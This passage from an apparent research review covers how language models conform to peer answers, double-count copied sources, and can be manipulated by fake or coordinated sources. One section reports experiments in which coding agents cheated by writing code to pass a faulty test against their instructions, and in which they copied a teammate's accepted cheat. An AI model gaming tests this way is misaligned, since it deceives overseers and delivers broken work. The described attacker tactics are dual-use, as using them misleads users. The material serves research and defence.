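On the science questions, the models were right about 37% of the time when answering alone. They kept 41% of those correct answers when the rest of the group agreed on a wrong one, which would reduce their accuracy to about 15%. Some of the answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses. Of the correct answers they had kept against one wrong peer, they gave up 34% in science and 15% in general knowledge when faced with four. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

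The majority's apparent identity also affects how often models follow it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models followed a unanimous wrong group 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the group on the model's own side and fell to 7.6% when it placed the group on the other side. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. An attacker may therefore be able to make fake sources more persuasive by choosing how they describe themselves.

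The strongest commercial models also conform to a group's answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found this in every model it tested, mainly when the group's answer was close to the one the model would have given on its own. Ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five, so a manipulator may gain little by adding more fake participants.

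Instructing a model to stand firm also makes it less likely to accept valid corrections, because a model that has only its own answer and the group's cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang proposed asking models to reflect on their answers. When Hussain and Nielbo tested a version of this on general knowledge, the share of correct answers that models kept rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of valid corrections they accepted fell by 15.3 points.

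Reasoning step by step before answering worked better when the model could derive the answer, as in mathematics. On those questions, reasoning helped the model keep 7.2 percentage points more of its correct answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. On questions of recall, it did not improve both. People often use web search for facts that can't be derived, so reasoning may help least where an assistant depends most on its sources. Reasoning also halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' test, from 13.3% to 6.7%.

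The models in these tests read short answers from supposed peers, not web pages, and the evidence on repeated pages is mixed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that giving a model up to five copies or paraphrases of a document barely changed how often it answered correctly. But in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2 and phi4 counted copied reports as separate reports when judging whether news claims were true. The difference may come from the task, because repetition adds nothing when a model only has to find an answer in a document, but can look like confirmation when it has to decide whether to believe a claim.

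### How an accepted cheat spreads among agents

AI agents that work in teams also read one another's work, along with labels that show whether a system accepted it. These labels are feedback signals, much like up-votes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested their influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents based on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

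In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1, so the agents were not simply following a majority. The 44% baseline is high, probably because these agents' instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

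Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated, probably in part because even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Behavior also differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

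Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. The study is strong evidence that a false sign of approval can spread bad behaviour among some agents. Vaid did not test whether such a sign can also spread false beliefs.

### Tracing copies to their origin

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each news report is right 70% of the time. If three independent reports support the claim, it is about 93% likely to be true. If two of them copied the third, the probability is 70%. An assistant that counts each copy as separate evidence will therefore be far too confident in the claim.

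*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes two common remedies, telling the model to count each source once and keeping only one page from each group of related sources. The instruction alone is unreliable, since Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored a note saying that the reports shared a source. Removing the copies before the model reads them is safer, but it can discard useful evidence if a second reporter used the same press release and also checked it.

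Software must first recognise the copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a detector that compared wording never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten. A better method checked whether each report added new names or quotations. With this method, the share of reworded lies that the judge accepted fell to 14% on real articles. In a harder simulated test, where the detector's mistakes were independent of one another, the share fell only from 67% to 41%.

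Even a detector that catches each copy 90% of the time will miss at least one of ten copies about 65% of the time, and a single miss makes one source look like two. An attacker can also invent new details for each version. Removing repetition made Llama 3.2 accept 10 percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

Coordination is even harder to detect than copying, because people who agree on a story can each write their own version. Sources can also share a mistake without coordinating. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents that share a model family or search the same documents may provide much less evidence than three independent sources.

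A search tool could borrow the idea behind Community Notes and give extra weight to agreement between sites that usually disagree. One operator could then create synthetic consensus by running sites that pretend to disagree. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute and giving less weight to very recent posts by ordinary users. They have not tested either measure, and either could make answers worse. Only one specialist site may cover a narrow technical question, and the first accurate account of an accident may be a new post by a witness.

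### Ignoring votes and admitting doubt

An assistant could also hide up-votes and review scores from the model. As with human readers, that is not enough if the forum has already sorted its comments by votes. Reading the comments in random order would remove the effect of the sorting, but it would also bring back the spam that honest users had voted down. Neither change would help in a data void, where a planted page can succeed without any votes.

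An assistant can warn users when the evidence is thin. Guerra and colleagues found that assistants attached a warning to only 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones, but the page appeared almost as often when the question was sceptical. People who already doubt a claim are therefore more likely to get a warning than people who just ask about it.

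An assistant could give a warning whenever it finds only one independent source, however the user words the question. But the warnings would also cast doubt on many true statements about small towns, rare diseases and new businesses. Users who saw them constantly might stop reading them.
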